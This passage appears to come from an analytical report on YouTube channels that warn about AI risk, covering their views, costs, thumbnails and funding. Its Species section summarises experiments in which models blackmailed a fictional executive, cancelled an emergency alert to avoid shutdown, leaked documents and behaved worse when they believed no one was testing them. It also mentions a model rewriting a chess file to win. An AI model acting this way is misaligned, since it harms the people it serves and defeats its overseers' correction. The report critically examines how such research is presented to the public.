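| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per view | 1.8 cents | 6.4 cents |
| Cost per watch hour, as published | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per watch hour, recalculated | $0.11 | $0.42 |

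Dividing $174,000 by 419,000 watch hours gives 41.5 cents per hour, slightly more than the published 39 cents. A figure of 39 cents would require a cost of about $163,000 or about 446,000 watch hours. Perhaps Messinger updated the cost or the hours after doing the division.

A larger discrepancy makes it unclear whether the second film held viewers better than the first. Its watch hours and views imply an average view of 9.3 minutes, or about 24% of the film. The published figure of 35% would mean an average of 13.6 minutes and a total of over 610,000 watch hours, at 28 cents per hour. The first film's figures are roughly consistent, at 9.4 minutes per view. So either the second film cost less per hour than Messinger calculated, or its average view was no longer than the first film's. An average view of 9.3 minutes would end while Grok's posts are still getting worse, and one of 13.6 minutes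 would end just after Floyd begins to explain why they matter.

The second film also had a higher click-through rate than the first, and 5.7% of its views led to a like, compared with about 4% for the first. Videos with smaller audiences tend to do well on such measures, though. The film had passed 3 million views by March 2026 and later won a Webby People's Voice award for documentary storytelling.

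Messinger offered three guesses about why the second film had fewer views than the first: people shared it less, the story "trails off" in the second half without much of an emotional climax, and a channel's second video is less of a novelty. Only 1.1% of the second film's traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 4% for the first, which suggests that people did share it less. But that is a difference of only about 326,000 views (30,000 against 356,000), and the first film had 6.2 million more views overall. Sharing can explain most of that gap only if the people who came from group chats and social media led YouTube to recommend the first film to many more. The first film had also been out three months longer, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because it got more daily views than the second on most days after the second came out.

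Another possibility is that YouTube recommends a video less when its subject is Hitler. Many creators bleep or avoid violent words for fear of this, and the film's blurb on 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* uses the spelling "Neo-N*zi". The film got enough viewer votes for YouTube's "hype" leaderboard but didn't appear on it. Messinger thought this might be a sign of suppression, but doubted that any suppression made much difference, since the film still drew a large audience and a normal number of comments for its views.

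Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, also recommended the film, telling his followers in a post to watch it twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. He had not posted there about anyone else's channel in the previous year. Messinger could see no clear effect on views. The post may have brought subscribers, since many people commented that they had subscribed because of Green, but the subscriber graph has no obvious bump. Green was asking people to watch a stranger's 39-minute film, which is a bigger request than watching an episode of a show they already follow, such as the SciShow episode that ControlAI supported.

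### The whole argument

Matt Reardon, who had criticized the first film for not making an argument, thought the MechaHitler film did better. The team still felt it had never made a complete case for fearing a loss of control over AI. Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that this made it "really convenient" that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both men had worked on AI safety for many years before they concluded that the research would come too late and began warning the public.

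Their book argues that companies grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what those systems end up wanting, that a superintelligence would almost certainly want something incompatible with human survival, and that people could not stop it. The film came out on 10 March 2026. 80,000 Hours introduces it with the story of Yudkowsky, who at 21 was a dropout trying to build superintelligence and soon became convinced that it would kill everyone.

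Like the first film, this one adapts a fictional scenario, in which an AI called Sable escapes human control and releases a virus. Floyd also interviewed Soares for five hours to understand his worldview as well as the book's argument. Other interviewees disagree about the book. They include US congressman Bill Foster, former Trump AI adviser Dean Ball, and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The team also says in the film where it disagrees with Soares and Yudkowsky. Including these disagreements partly answers the complaint that the first film left out the dispute over its claims.

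One commenter on the film's Effective Altruism Forum announcement liked the production but couldn't tell how Sable had stopped its competitors, why the virus stopped at 10%, or what Sable was trying to achieve when it went on to cause human extinction. Another, who had worked on documentaries about factory farming, thought the film might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on viewers. AI risk is a familiar subject on the forum, so if somebody there lost track of the plot, plenty of newcomers probably did too.

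The team tried harder this time to tell viewers what to do next. It built a web page that sorts people by whether they need more background, more skills or a list of opportunities. A commenter pointed out that the page had little for people who did not want to work in AI safety, and suggested adding advice on donating and a way to meet people.

By May 2026 the film had passed 1 million views. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advert for a senior operations job, reports that all three films had done so, but gives individual totals only for the first two, over 10 million and over 3 million. The third had probably drawn fewer than either. As a rough estimate, if it had exactly 1 million views of 9.3 minutes each and cost $174,000, like the second, an hour of viewing would cost about $1.12. That is around ten times the first film's figure, but far below the $20 or so an hour that 80,000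 Hours was originally prepared to pay. The film probably cost more than $174,000, because the writing took much longer, but it also had more than 1 million views.

The team can apparently reach a million people with a film on a subject of its choice, at least 20 times the audience it expected for its first, but it has not come close to repeating the first film's success.

### Dozens of thumbnails

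The team can't predict which thumbnails will work, so it makes dozens for each film, most of them after the release. 80,000 Hours reports that at least two of the three winning thumbnails, and possibly all three, did not exist on launch day. The team once tested thumbnails beforehand with paid advertisements, but the results did not correlate well with how the thumbnails performed on YouTube.

At launch, the team enters a few favourite thumbnails in YouTube's testing tool, and somebody checks the results almost continuously for the first few days. The tool updates about every half hour. A test usually runs for about six hours because the numbers often change considerably between the third hour and the sixth, but the team drops a version sooner if it is clearly failing. The designers make the next versions similar to what worked when a thumbnail or the film is doing well, and try something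 more different when nothing stands out. The team usually changes the title at a different time so it can tell which change had an effect. If views are low and a test isn't producing useful information, the team may stop testing and leave the best thumbnail up while YouTube looks for an audience.

In thumbnails, large text has worked well and graphs have worked surprisingly well. Showing Floyd's face sometimes helps, as does quoting an enthusiastic comment, though the team suspects this works only if the comment is very specific.

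When tests are stopped early and dozens of versions are tried, some will look better by chance. This matters little for choosing a thumbnail, because picking the wrong one of two nearly equal versions loses few views. It matters more for general lessons, such as the one about graphs, which other channels might copy. The first tests may also favour whatever appeals to existing fans, who often see a new video first, which is a good reason to keep testing after the audience has widened.

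### A bigger team and a slower schedule

Messinger had said that averaging more than three months per video seemed bad if AGI might be close. The second film came out about three months after the first, but the third took another five. The team had attempted something more ambitious and avoided releasing it during the winter holidays.

Scripts remain the main bottleneck. Phoebe Brooks, who directed the earlier films, joined full time, and the team hired Sage Bergerson as an operations associate, bringing the full-time staff to four. The team also contracted another editor and an animator. In March 2026 it planned to have Brooks, Floyd and an outside writer work on separate scripts at the same time. A fourth film was in production by May, with Brooks as creative lead. The third is the newest film on *Our videos*.

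In *Open Contracting Position on the Video Team*, 80,000 Hours sought a writer to sit with Floyd for three or four hours a day, three or four weeks a quarter, and ask him questions such as "Are you avoiding any part of the writing?" At $30 to $60 an hour and five days a week, this would cost between $1,350 and $4,800 a quarter, which is very little if it gets a script finished sooner.

The full-time jobs were a larger commitment. 80,000 Hours' second *Open position* (2026) offered $125,000 to $145,000 to manage Floyd's projects and help with his scripts. The senior operations job paid $151,000 to $196,000 in the Bay Area, and its duties included planning a second channel, running a Discord community for viewers and reaching people on the Chinese platforms Bilibili and WeChat. Together, the two salaries would total $276,000 to $341,000 a year, more than the MechaHitler film cost. They would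 add roughly $70,000 to $85,000 to the cost of each film at four films a year, or twice that at two.

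## Species, an independent channel about progress towards AGI

Species | Documenting AGI is Drew Spartz's own channel rather than an organization's. Its videos are narrated documentaries about AI research, AI companies and possible catastrophes, and Spartz publishes lists of their sources. One of the videos has had about as many views as AI in Context's AI 2027 film.

The channel's early videos drew fewer views than its later ones. Four videos from roughly January to March 2025 had between 16,000 and 79,000 views each by late August. *Why Everyone Suddenly Believes in AGI by 2029*, released around April, had 670,000, and every later video had at least 220,000 except one that was three days old. In late August the channel had 73,400 subscribers and 15 videos, most of them between 10 and 20 minutes long. Eight months later it had more than 300,000 subscribers, according to The Philadelphia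 Inquirer.

Much of that growth probably came from a single video. Up to August, Species had gained one subscriber for roughly every 75 views, while AI in Context's first film gained one for every 45. At those rates, a video with 10 million views would bring in 130,000 to 220,000 subscribers. Species added about 227,000. Spartz was not publishing especially often. Social Discovery's *Species*, a profile of the channel, calls the videos biweekly but also gives an average of one 18-minute video every 28 days.

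### From blackmail to murder

*It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown* came out on 1 October 2025. It is about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened to expose an employee's affair to avoid being shut down. Spartz told the Frame Fellowship's audience in Berkeley that the video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found buried in Anthropic's report, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

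The video must have flopped only briefly, because by 8 October Abramovitch was telling readers that it was doing better than AI in Context's AI 2027 film. He presumably meant for its age, since that film had about 6 million views by then.

This is a single before-and-after comparison, reported by the person who made the change. Spartz may have changed the thumbnail as well, and YouTube might have shown the video to more people anyway. Still, there is good reason to think the word mattered. The press had covered the blackmail in June, and the video opens as if viewers have seen the headlines, so a title about blackmail offered them something they already knew.

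### What Anthropic tested

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. Most versions gave the model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model could read the firm's messages and send its own. It learned from one email that an executive called Kyle planned to wipe and replace it at 5 p.m., and from another that Kyle was having an affair. In some versions, other emails showed colleagues failing to talk Kyle out of the plan, which gave the model reason to think polite persuasion would fail too.

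Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The "murder" comes from a second test, which Anthropic designed to see whether there was anything the models would refuse to do. Kyle is trapped in a server room and running out of oxygen. An automatic alert to the emergency services passes through the AI, which can cancel it. The models cancelled it in about 60% of runs on average. Claude Opus 4 did so in 65% and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

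Anthropic also ran versions with no threat of replacement, and no model blackmailed anyone in them. Salib considers this strong evidence that the threat caused the behaviour. He adds that an earlier, different experiment had practically told models to misbehave by instructing them that nothing mattered except their goal. Anthropic gave no such instruction, and blackmail rates stayed high even when the model had no explicit goal.

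The company's researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that models in real deployments usually have other options. They called the lethal test "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely to occur in reality than the blackmail.

### Whether the title is fair

Most of the models did what Spartz's title describes, within the fictional scenario the researchers had given them. Salib, a law professor, also calls it murder. He argues that if a person wrote down reasoning like the models' before such an act, a court would call it intent. He claims only that the models' behaviour is purposeful, not that they have real intentions, and he concedes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached its decision.

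Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) is much more critical, arguing that signs of autonomy in such experiments disappear when the procedure, training and instructions are examined closely, and that alarming results keep AI safety research funded and in the news. The runs without a threat are evidence against the first claim, at least for this experiment, because the same models behaved well when they weren't about to be replaced. But the criticism of the procedure is fair, because the researchers had removed nearly every harmless way out. The results therefore show what models do in that situation but give little indication of how often they would face it.

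The word "literally" in the video's title is hard to defend, because both the employee and the server room were fictional. According to the transcript in Playing in the World Game's blog post *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), the narration calls the experiment a "sting operation", speaks of scenarios, and mentions a "controlled setting" near the end, but never says that the employee was made up. Most viewers probably work this out, but "It Begins" in the title encourages them to think that something has happened in the real world.

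The narration has a worse problem than the title. Spartz says that he reviewed the paper, that the researchers had not biased the models in any way, and that "the prompts were totally neutral". Nobody told the models to blackmail or kill, but Anthropic itself said that it had built the scenarios to leave the models few options, and the video omits this. A viewer who reasonably wonders whether the researchers pushed the models towards these results gets a misleading answer.

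The video also presents this as happening to "every major model". It lists "Claude Sonnet", without a version number, among the models that tried to kill the employee over 90% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that never did. Mentioning that exception would have made the story less frightening and more interesting, since something about that model's training or reasoning had made it behave differently.

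Elsewhere, Spartz presents evidence that complicates his story. He reports that a plain instruction not to use people's private affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. He also reports that the model blackmailed in 6.5% of cases when it believed it was in a test, against 55% when it believed the situation was real. Spartz concludes that the model hides its bad behaviour when it thinks people are watching. Salib similarly concludes that models might behave worse in real use than in tests.

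The video omits one of Anthropic's tests, in which a model received information that its employer's plans conflicted with its assigned goal, and a competitor asked it for confidential documents. Anthropic made clear that the model would not be replaced if it refused. All 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time, with rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. This is arguably the most useful result in the report for a company thinking of giving an AI access to its email.

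### A later explanation

Spartz spends much of the video explaining why a chatbot would do such things. Companies train models to get the highest possible score, he says, and sometimes the easiest way to get one is to cheat. In one simulation, an algorithm meant to design a fast creature designed a very tall one that fell over. OpenAI's o3 model, told to beat a chess program, rewrote the file that stored the positions of the pieces. A more capable model is better at cheating. It can also plan far enough ahead to predict that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal, so it will resist being switched off whatever that goal is. AI safety researchers call this last idea *instrumental convergence*.

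Seven months later, Anthropic published a different explanation of its models' behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, either directly or through lessons learned on other tasks. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training for Claude 4, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chats without the tools an email agent has. In unfamiliar situations, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs tend to in stories, probably because its training data included a good deal of science fiction.

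Two results support this. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing somebody else. When the researchers trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about how Claude should behave, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Spartz could not have known this in October 2025, and the finding covers only Anthropic's models. Still, it weakens the link the video draws between cheating at chess and killing an employee. It also suggests another explanation for the gap between 6.5% and 55%, because a model may still be playing a role when it writes that a situation is real.

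The video describes these as "the very same models that you use today", which is out of date for Claude users. Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in this test, according to The Jerusalem Post, although Anthropic still treats the wider problem as unsolved. A perfect score can mislead because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

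### Takeover stories

Spartz also told the Berkeley audience that he had decided to move away from AI industry news and towards narrative videos, including some about different ways a superhuman AI could take over the world. He said that telling stories about an AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". This is a blunter reason than Messinger and Floyd's, which was about trust. It concerns how a story makes people feel, not what they believe a month later.

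The change was gradual. Three of the 15 videos on the channel in August 2025 already had takeover scenarios in their titles. Of the ten released from October 2025 to May 2026, two clearly have one in their titles: *POV: What You Would See During an AI Takeover* and *The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War - A Realistic Scenario*. Others cover jobs, an experiment with 1,000 AIs in the game Minecraft, and an AI that "tried to escape the lab".

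A takeover story does not guarantee a large audience. Spartz's own adaptation of AI 2027, nearly 38 minutes long, had 2.86 million views by late August 2025, 13 times the median for the channel's other recent videos. It apparently came out a few weeks before AI in Context's film, so that film's success cannot explain its early views. About a month later Spartz released the 27-minute *How AI Takeover Could Happen In 2 Years: A Scenario*, which had 610,000 views by the same date.

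The second video was newer, but that explains only part of the difference. YouTube gives ages in whole months, so the AI 2027 video had averaged between 32,000 and 48,000 views a day and the later one between 10,000 and 20,000. Both were long takeover scenarios made by the same person for the same channel in the same summer, so the gap fits the earlier evidence that AI 2027 was an unusually attractive subject. There is less support for the theory that stories in general attract viewers, since the later video's 610,000 views were fewer than those of *Why Everyone Suddenly Believes in AGI by 2029*, whose title does not promise a story.

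Spartz ends the murder video by recommending what he calls "the most detailed evidence-based takeover scenario ever written", almost certainly his AI 2027 video. That description is generous, because the scenario's date began as one forecaster's judgement.

### What a million views earns

Spartz told Abramovitch in September 2025 that he had spent $100,000 on all the channel's videos, and that $200,000 would be a fair total including about a year of his own time. The second $100,000 is therefore the value of his work, and probably not a salary. Abramovitch told another creator that he had counted everyone's unpaid time, which had hurt Species "quite severely" in his comparison, though the channel still ranked near the top.

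The source of the cash is less clear. Abramovitch describes grants to several other channels but mentions none to Species, which he lists among those that earn money from their content. He also writes that some creators, whom he doesn't name, had large savings and were not being paid. While at Nonlinear, an organization that supports AI safety projects, Spartz helped find the money for a small programme of grants to podcasts and other media, according to Hear This Idea's *Amplify grantees*. His Manifund profile shows that he also gave $2,000 to another creator's TikTok channel about AI safety.

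Advertising had covered only a small part of the channel's costs by then. In comments on Abramovitch's article, Spartz said he had earned about $4 per thousand views on his shortest video, a 10-minute one, and about $7 on his longest, a 40-minute one. He called this figure CPM, but YouTube's term for what the creator receives is RPM. Long videos earn more per view because YouTube shows more advertisements in them. At $7 per thousand views, the AI 2027 video would have earned about $20,000 by late August. At $4 to $7, the other 11 videos with known view counts would have earned a total of $11,000 to $19,000. Together, these earnings are at most a fifth of the $200,000.

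Spartz says sponsors usually pay five to ten times the advertising rate, and that a video with a million views might bring in $30,000 to $70,000 from sponsors, "with wide error bars". Applying his multiples to his own advertising rates gives a slightly wider range. The table compares these amounts with the average cost of a Species video, which is about $13,300 if 15 videos cost $200,000.

| Source of income | Income from a million views | Views needed to cover $13,300 |
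|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | $4,000–$7,000 | 1.9–3.3 million |
| A sponsor | $20,000–$70,000 | 190,000–670,000 |
| Both | $24,000–$77,000 | 170,000–550,000 |

Of the 12 Species videos with known view counts in August 2025, only the AI 2027 video had enough views to cover its cost through advertising alone. With a sponsor as well, between three and seven would have covered their costs. These estimates use general industry rates, and Spartz did not say how many of his videos had sponsors. Sponsors also usually agree on a price before a video is released, so an unexpected hit earns less from sponsorship than the table implies.

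Spartz uses the same prices to argue against making short-form videos, whose views he says are worth 10 to 100 times less to advertisers and sponsors. He treats the lower price as a sign of less influence, and says people who make short clips can hardly get their viewers to buy a product or join a Discord server, "let alone join a protest". Price is an objective number, unlike most measures of influence, but it reflects how readily viewers spend money, and a channel about AI risk has a different purpose. Spartz grants that short videos may be useful as a first introduction, which may be why he gave money to the TikTok channel.

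Revenue from long videos depends on a few hits. Spartz wrote on Manifund that a video 10% better than its competitors might get ten times as many views. Replacing a word in the title takes a minute, but it earned far more than any extra research would have. At Spartz's advertising rates, 10 million views are worth $40,000 to $70,000. With about 260,000 views, the median for Species videos in August, the video would have earned $1,000 to $1,800.

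Disappointed viewers may leave early, which limits this somewhat but hardly affects the murder video. The narrator says within the first few sentences that an AI tried to murder an employee, and later describes how. Viewers get what the title promised, so they have no reason to leave, whether or not the prompts were neutral.

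## SciencePetr, a channel started by a former Veritasium video maker

Petr Lebedev wrote and directed dozens of videos for Veritasium before turning to AI risk. He started SciencePetr in 2026 and wants it to become the "Veritasium for AI safety", with videos that are neither preachy nor amateurish. Funders value his experience, and BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free courses on AI safety, paid $120,000 for three videos. But SciencePetr had only about 40,000 subscribers in mid-2026, while Veritasium has more than 20 million.

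### Finding the angle

Lebedev's funding appeal calls him a physics PhD. His doctorate is in physics education research, which is closer to his current work. According to *Edit out the boring bits*, a profile in The Brilliant from his Veritasium years, he studied how multimedia affects the way first-year students learn physics at the University of Sydney.

Derek Muller, who created Veritasium, often starts his videos with something viewers get wrong. Scientific American describes one in which he asked people what would happen to a stretched Slinky dropped from a roof. They guessed that it would fall. Slow-motion footage shows the bottom hanging in the air until a compression wave reaches it from above. Muller thinks the discomfort of being wrong helps people learn and keeps them watching.

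As another example, Lebedev told The Brilliant that it is hard to make people care about cosmic rays because few know what they are. Veritasium therefore approached the subject through elections, plane crashes and video game glitches, which people do care about and in which cosmic rays have played a part.

He did most of this work behind the scenes. He described himself as an introvert and called appearing on camera more often a long-term goal, so most Veritasium viewers had no reason to know who he was. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that AI safety groups have also approached Veritasium's hosts directly. A video on Veritasium would reach the channel's existing audience, but a group that hires one of its former writers has to find its own viewers.

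### Palisade's first long video

Palisade Research made Lebedev its head of science communication. It mainly does research and is known for experiments in which AI models cheated at chess or got around attempts to shut them down. In December 2025 it had about seven months of funding left and was asking donors to fund, among other things, two or three more people for science communication.

In 2025 Palisade also tested its explanations in about 65 sessions. Staff explained the AI situation to small groups of paid participants, noted what confused them, and revised the explanation for the next group. This applies the Slinky method to AI, since explainers have to know what people wrongly believe before they can correct it in a video.

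Palisade released *No One Understands Why AI Works* on 19 February 2026 and launched its YouTube channel the same day. *New video from Palisade Research* (peterbarnett, 2026) describes it as a long video on the history of AI, made by Lebedev. The video is mainly meant to get people to understand the phrase "AIs aren't programmed, they're grown". It gives viewers more background than usual and is meant not to feel like typical AI safety communication.

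Lebedev reports that his work with Geoffrey Hinton at Palisade reached 800,000 views. He is probably referring to the same video, since it is the only one from Palisade that he links to. If so, it reached that total on a channel that had no subscribers on the day of release. This is a very good start, given that AI in Context had hoped for at most 50,000 views for its first film, although that film had 11 times as many views as Lebedev's by December 2025. A hit does not require a background at Veritasium, since neither AI in Context's director nor Spartz came from there.

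In June 2026, the founder of the Frame Fellowship used Lebedev as the example of a communicator working inside a research organization in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. Lebedev has since asked donors to fund full-time work on his own channel. Palisade keeps the channel he helped launch and its subscribers, but needs someone else to make the videos.

### "What is an atom?"

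In his appeal on Manifund, Lebedev asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1942 about a secret desert laboratory where brilliant people were going to split the atom and release unimaginable energy. He writes that the average person would have asked what an atom was. He thinks the public is in the same position now, with campaigners asking people for opinions about deceptive alignment (when an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals) and self-improving AI before they have any working idea of what a neural network is.

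He thinks the task is harder in some ways than it was in 1942. Hiroshima and Nagasaki eventually made the atom's power undeniable, but there may be no such demonstration of AI's power until it is too late. Experts disagree in public, and the technology improves while someone is still explaining it. People encounter AI as a fun consumer product, and many have used only worse models because the best ones cost $20 a month.

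The argument is strongest against the mistaken belief that programmers write an AI's behaviour line by line. Someone who believes this will assume that programmers can find a bad line and delete it, so warnings about losing control sound like science fiction. Learning that developers train a neural network, and cannot simply read its aims off its code, removes that objection.

The 1942 comparison also weakens Lebedev's argument. Most people who came to fear nuclear weapons after Hiroshima couldn't have explained fission, but they had seen what a bomb did to a city. People also have opinions about medicines and aircraft without knowing how they work. In the polls Wiblin cites, large majorities were already worried about the pace of AI. A person can reach a sensible view by trusting the right experts. Lebedev's best answer is probably his point that experts disagree, because a viewer who has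 to choose between Hinton and LeCun needs some understanding of their disagreement.

Explaining neural networks only partly addresses whether AI systems will be dangerous, which is disputed even though it is uncontroversial that developers train them. In a February 2026 episode of the podcast Shirtloads of Science (2026), Lebedev discussed how AI systems are "grown, not programmed" and described Palisade Research's work on models that resist shutdown. The idea that AI systems are grown makes such resistance easier to believe, but it doesn't show how often models resist. In its own tests with a robot, Palisade found that an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

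### A video about a graph

Lebedev's appeal described one of his next projects as a video about the METR graph, which shows how long the tasks are that successive AI models can complete. When the video came out, he described it as being about benchmarks (standard tests of AI) and listed three, MMLU, HLE and RLI, before the graph. The first description may have been shorthand, but putting the tests first fits his approach in the atom story, since the graph is hard to judge without knowing how people normally measure AI.

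MMLU is an exam covering many academic and professional subjects. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, according to Understanding AI, and differences that small may be random noise. HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, is a harder replacement. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%, so HLE will probably stop being useful too. RLI, the Remote Labor Index, uses projects like those companies give to freelancers instead of exam questions.

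A viewer who knows all this can see why METR measures tasks in minutes and hours. That scale has no upper limit, although METR still has to find tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Somebody who sees only the graph on social media notices a steep curve and feels vaguely alarmed.

Many people do see it that way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the workforce or threaten everyone's survival, and argues that the underlying benchmark is almost no guide to either. The graph's critics already know what a benchmark is. They question whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work and whether the trend will continue. An introduction to benchmarks lets viewers follow that argument but can't settle it, so there is a limit to how much of the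 public disagreement about AI Lebedev can resolve by teaching.

### $40,000 a video

Lebedev lists two sources of money for SciencePetr: $35,000 from the Future of Life Institute and BlueDot's $120,000, or $40,000 for each of the three videos. BlueDot had previously hired Mateus de Sousa to make short-form videos, according to *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?*

BlueDot Impact's *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see* explains why someone like Lebedev appeals to the organization. BlueDot would rather help people who are already excellent at writing, filming and editing move into AI safety than teach AI safety people to make videos. It also notes that AI safety organizations hesitate to hire creators who don't know the field, for fear they will handle the material irresponsibly. Lebedev has video experience and has worked at Palisade. BlueDot gave creators more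 than $200,000 over six months, and if that total includes Lebedev's commission, he received up to 60% of it.

SciencePetr's contract editors and animators also come from Veritasium. This is an advantage of hiring someone from a large channel, because a newcomer would not know which editors and animators to contact. But their time is expensive, and Lebedev also wants to hire a full-time writer, someone to run operations and more freelancers, and eventually to start a podcast.

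Lebedev plans 12 to 18 videos a year, which would cost $480,000 to $720,000 at BlueDot's price. The $155,000 he has received would pay for fewer than four videos at that price, or for a year of videos at $8,600 to $12,900 each. Even $12,900 is slightly less than the average Species video cost, and Spartz didn't have to pay Veritasium animators. So Lebedev needs several more commissions, substantial advertising and sponsorship income, or cheaper videos.

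His appeal doesn't include view counts for SciencePetr's videos or identify the three that BlueDot paid for, so donors can't use it to calculate a cost per view. They can still work out how many views a $40,000 video would need to match the other channels' cost per view.

| Channel or film | Its cost per view | Views a $40,000 video needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context's MechaHitler film, by December 2025 | 6.4 cents | 620,000 |
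| Species, all videos up to August 2025 | About 3.6 cents | 1.1 million |
| AI in Context's first film, by December 2025 | 1.8 cents | 2.2 million |

At this price, the Palisade video's 800,000 views would beat the MechaHitler film but not the other two. The table is a little unfair to Lebedev because BlueDot's payment may cover more than making the video, while the other figures depend on guesses about the value of staff time.

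BlueDot also wants people to take its courses more than it wants views. It has trained just over 5,000 people since 2022, so even a modest response would matter. If a commissioned video got a million views and one viewer in 10,000 took a course, BlueDot would gain 100 students at $400 each. With 100,000 views and the same response rate, each student would cost $4,000. It also matters which course they choose, since one of BlueDot's courses is a free introduction and another involves 25 hours of discussion.

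### Beyond the first subscribers

Lebedev gives three ways SciencePetr could fail. He thinks the most likely is that its videos reach existing subscribers but YouTube recommends them to few other people. He calls this "a known, specific problem, not a quality one" and adds that titles and thumbnails are hard.

YouTube says a video's wider audience depends largely on how its first viewers respond, which makes that distinction doubtful. If a video doesn't spread, something about its subject, title, opening or length probably doesn't appeal to the people who see it. Even if the science is excellent, the title and opening minute are part of making a video, and Veritasium is very good at both.

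SciencePetr reached strangers at first, because a new channel has no subscribers to rely on. Its 40,000 subscribers must have come through recommendations, links from elsewhere or people who already knew Lebedev's work. If SciencePetr gained as many subscribers per view as AI in Context's first film or the early Species videos, it had between 1.8 million and 3 million views in its first few months. This estimate is rough, because people who already follow a creator subscribe more readily. It fits the account of the Frame Fellowship's founder, who wrote in an endorsement on Manifund that the first few videos did extremely well. The founder is not a neutral judge, since Lebedev mentors the fellows. However, Lebedev's worry about a plateau is also compatible with a strong start.

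The channel's mix of subjects may be part of the difficulty. Its early videos covered a shop run by the company Andon Labs, *cognitive offloading* (letting a tool do one's thinking) and Anthropic's model Mythos. Someone who subscribed after watching a video about a shop might not click on one about benchmarks, and YouTube would then be less likely to show it to others.

The second danger is that chasing views could make the channel less serious. Lebedev thinks the incentives push in that direction and argues that donations help him resist them. His cosmic-ray video shows that he is willing to use an exciting angle. Rigged elections and plane crashes are as dramatic as anything in Spartz's titles, but there is a physical explanation for how cosmic rays could cause them. A comparable video about AI would need a real incident that viewers could understand without first learning the vocabulary,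 and such incidents are much rarer than alarming laboratory results.

Lebedev also names himself as a constraint, since he runs SciencePetr mostly alone. AI in Context had four full-time staff by March 2026 and had taken eight months to release three long films. Spartz's channel Species averages about 13 videos a year, so Lebedev's target is possible for a small team, but Spartz doesn't try to match the look of Veritasium.

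If SciencePetr fails, Lebedev expects it to remain a "respected-but-small niche channel", with little risk of doing harm. Donors would lose the chance to fund something else with that money. The money for one BlueDot commission would pay for three average Species videos.

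## Grants and training programmes for creators

Few people have, like Lebedev, both experience with video and experience working at an AI safety organization, so funders have tried to increase their number. The Future of Life Institute pays creators through its Digital Media Accelerator. The Frame Fellowship trains a small group in San Francisco. Plz Don't Kill Us housed dozens of people in a converted hotel in Berkeley for a month and required them to post every day.

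| | Digital Media Accelerator | Frame Fellowship, first cohort | Plz Don't Kill Us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Since 2025 | Eight weeks, January–March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Selection | Prefers creators with a following | 11 fellows from over 150 applicants | Two organizers picked nearly 60 fellows |
| Support | Grants, with a planned total of $100,000 a month | Funding, studio space and mentors | Free lodging and a reported $2,000 stipend |
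| Main condition | Creators disclose the grant | 60% of output concerns AI's effects on society | One short video a day on any subject |
| Output | 30 projects by April 2026 | Over 260 pieces, about 7 million views | Up to about 1,800 videos |
| Basis of the output figure | The institute's own count | The founder's own estimate | Number of fellows multiplied by days |

### Grants from the Future of Life Institute

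The accelerator pays for more than YouTube videos. The Future of Life Institute suggests a TikTok account for daily AI news, a newsletter about new safety papers, or a short series about AGI and jobs on an account that normally covers education. The education account shows why the institute prefers creators with existing followers, most of whom would never look for a channel about AI risk. But if the account covered AI safety as regularly as the institute would like, it would gradually become an AI account and might lose the audience that made it attractive.

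The Washington Post, in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, got the figure of 30 projects from the institute's head of communications and the figure of $100,000 a month from its application form. A year of spending at that rate would average $40,000 per project, close to the $35,000 that SciencePetr received. But the $100,000 was a planned amount, and the institute may have spent more or less.

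The disclosure rule requires creators only to name their funder "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which leaves the wording and placement largely to them. A spoken credit at the start of a video and a line at the bottom of its description might both satisfy the rule, but far more viewers would notice the spoken credit.

The institute's choice of topics favours its own view that companies should build "Tool AI", systems that help people rather than replace them. Its priorities since September 2026 include how to get from the industry's "race-to-replace" to "a more pro-human path". A creator who thinks automating most jobs would be good could presumably still apply, but probably wouldn't be selected.

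The institute warns that reviews are taking longer than normal, which is a problem for applicants with deadlines. Vin Sixsmith, for example, applied to the accelerator for money to attend the first Frame Fellowship and was still looking for funds about two weeks before it began.

### The Frame Fellowship

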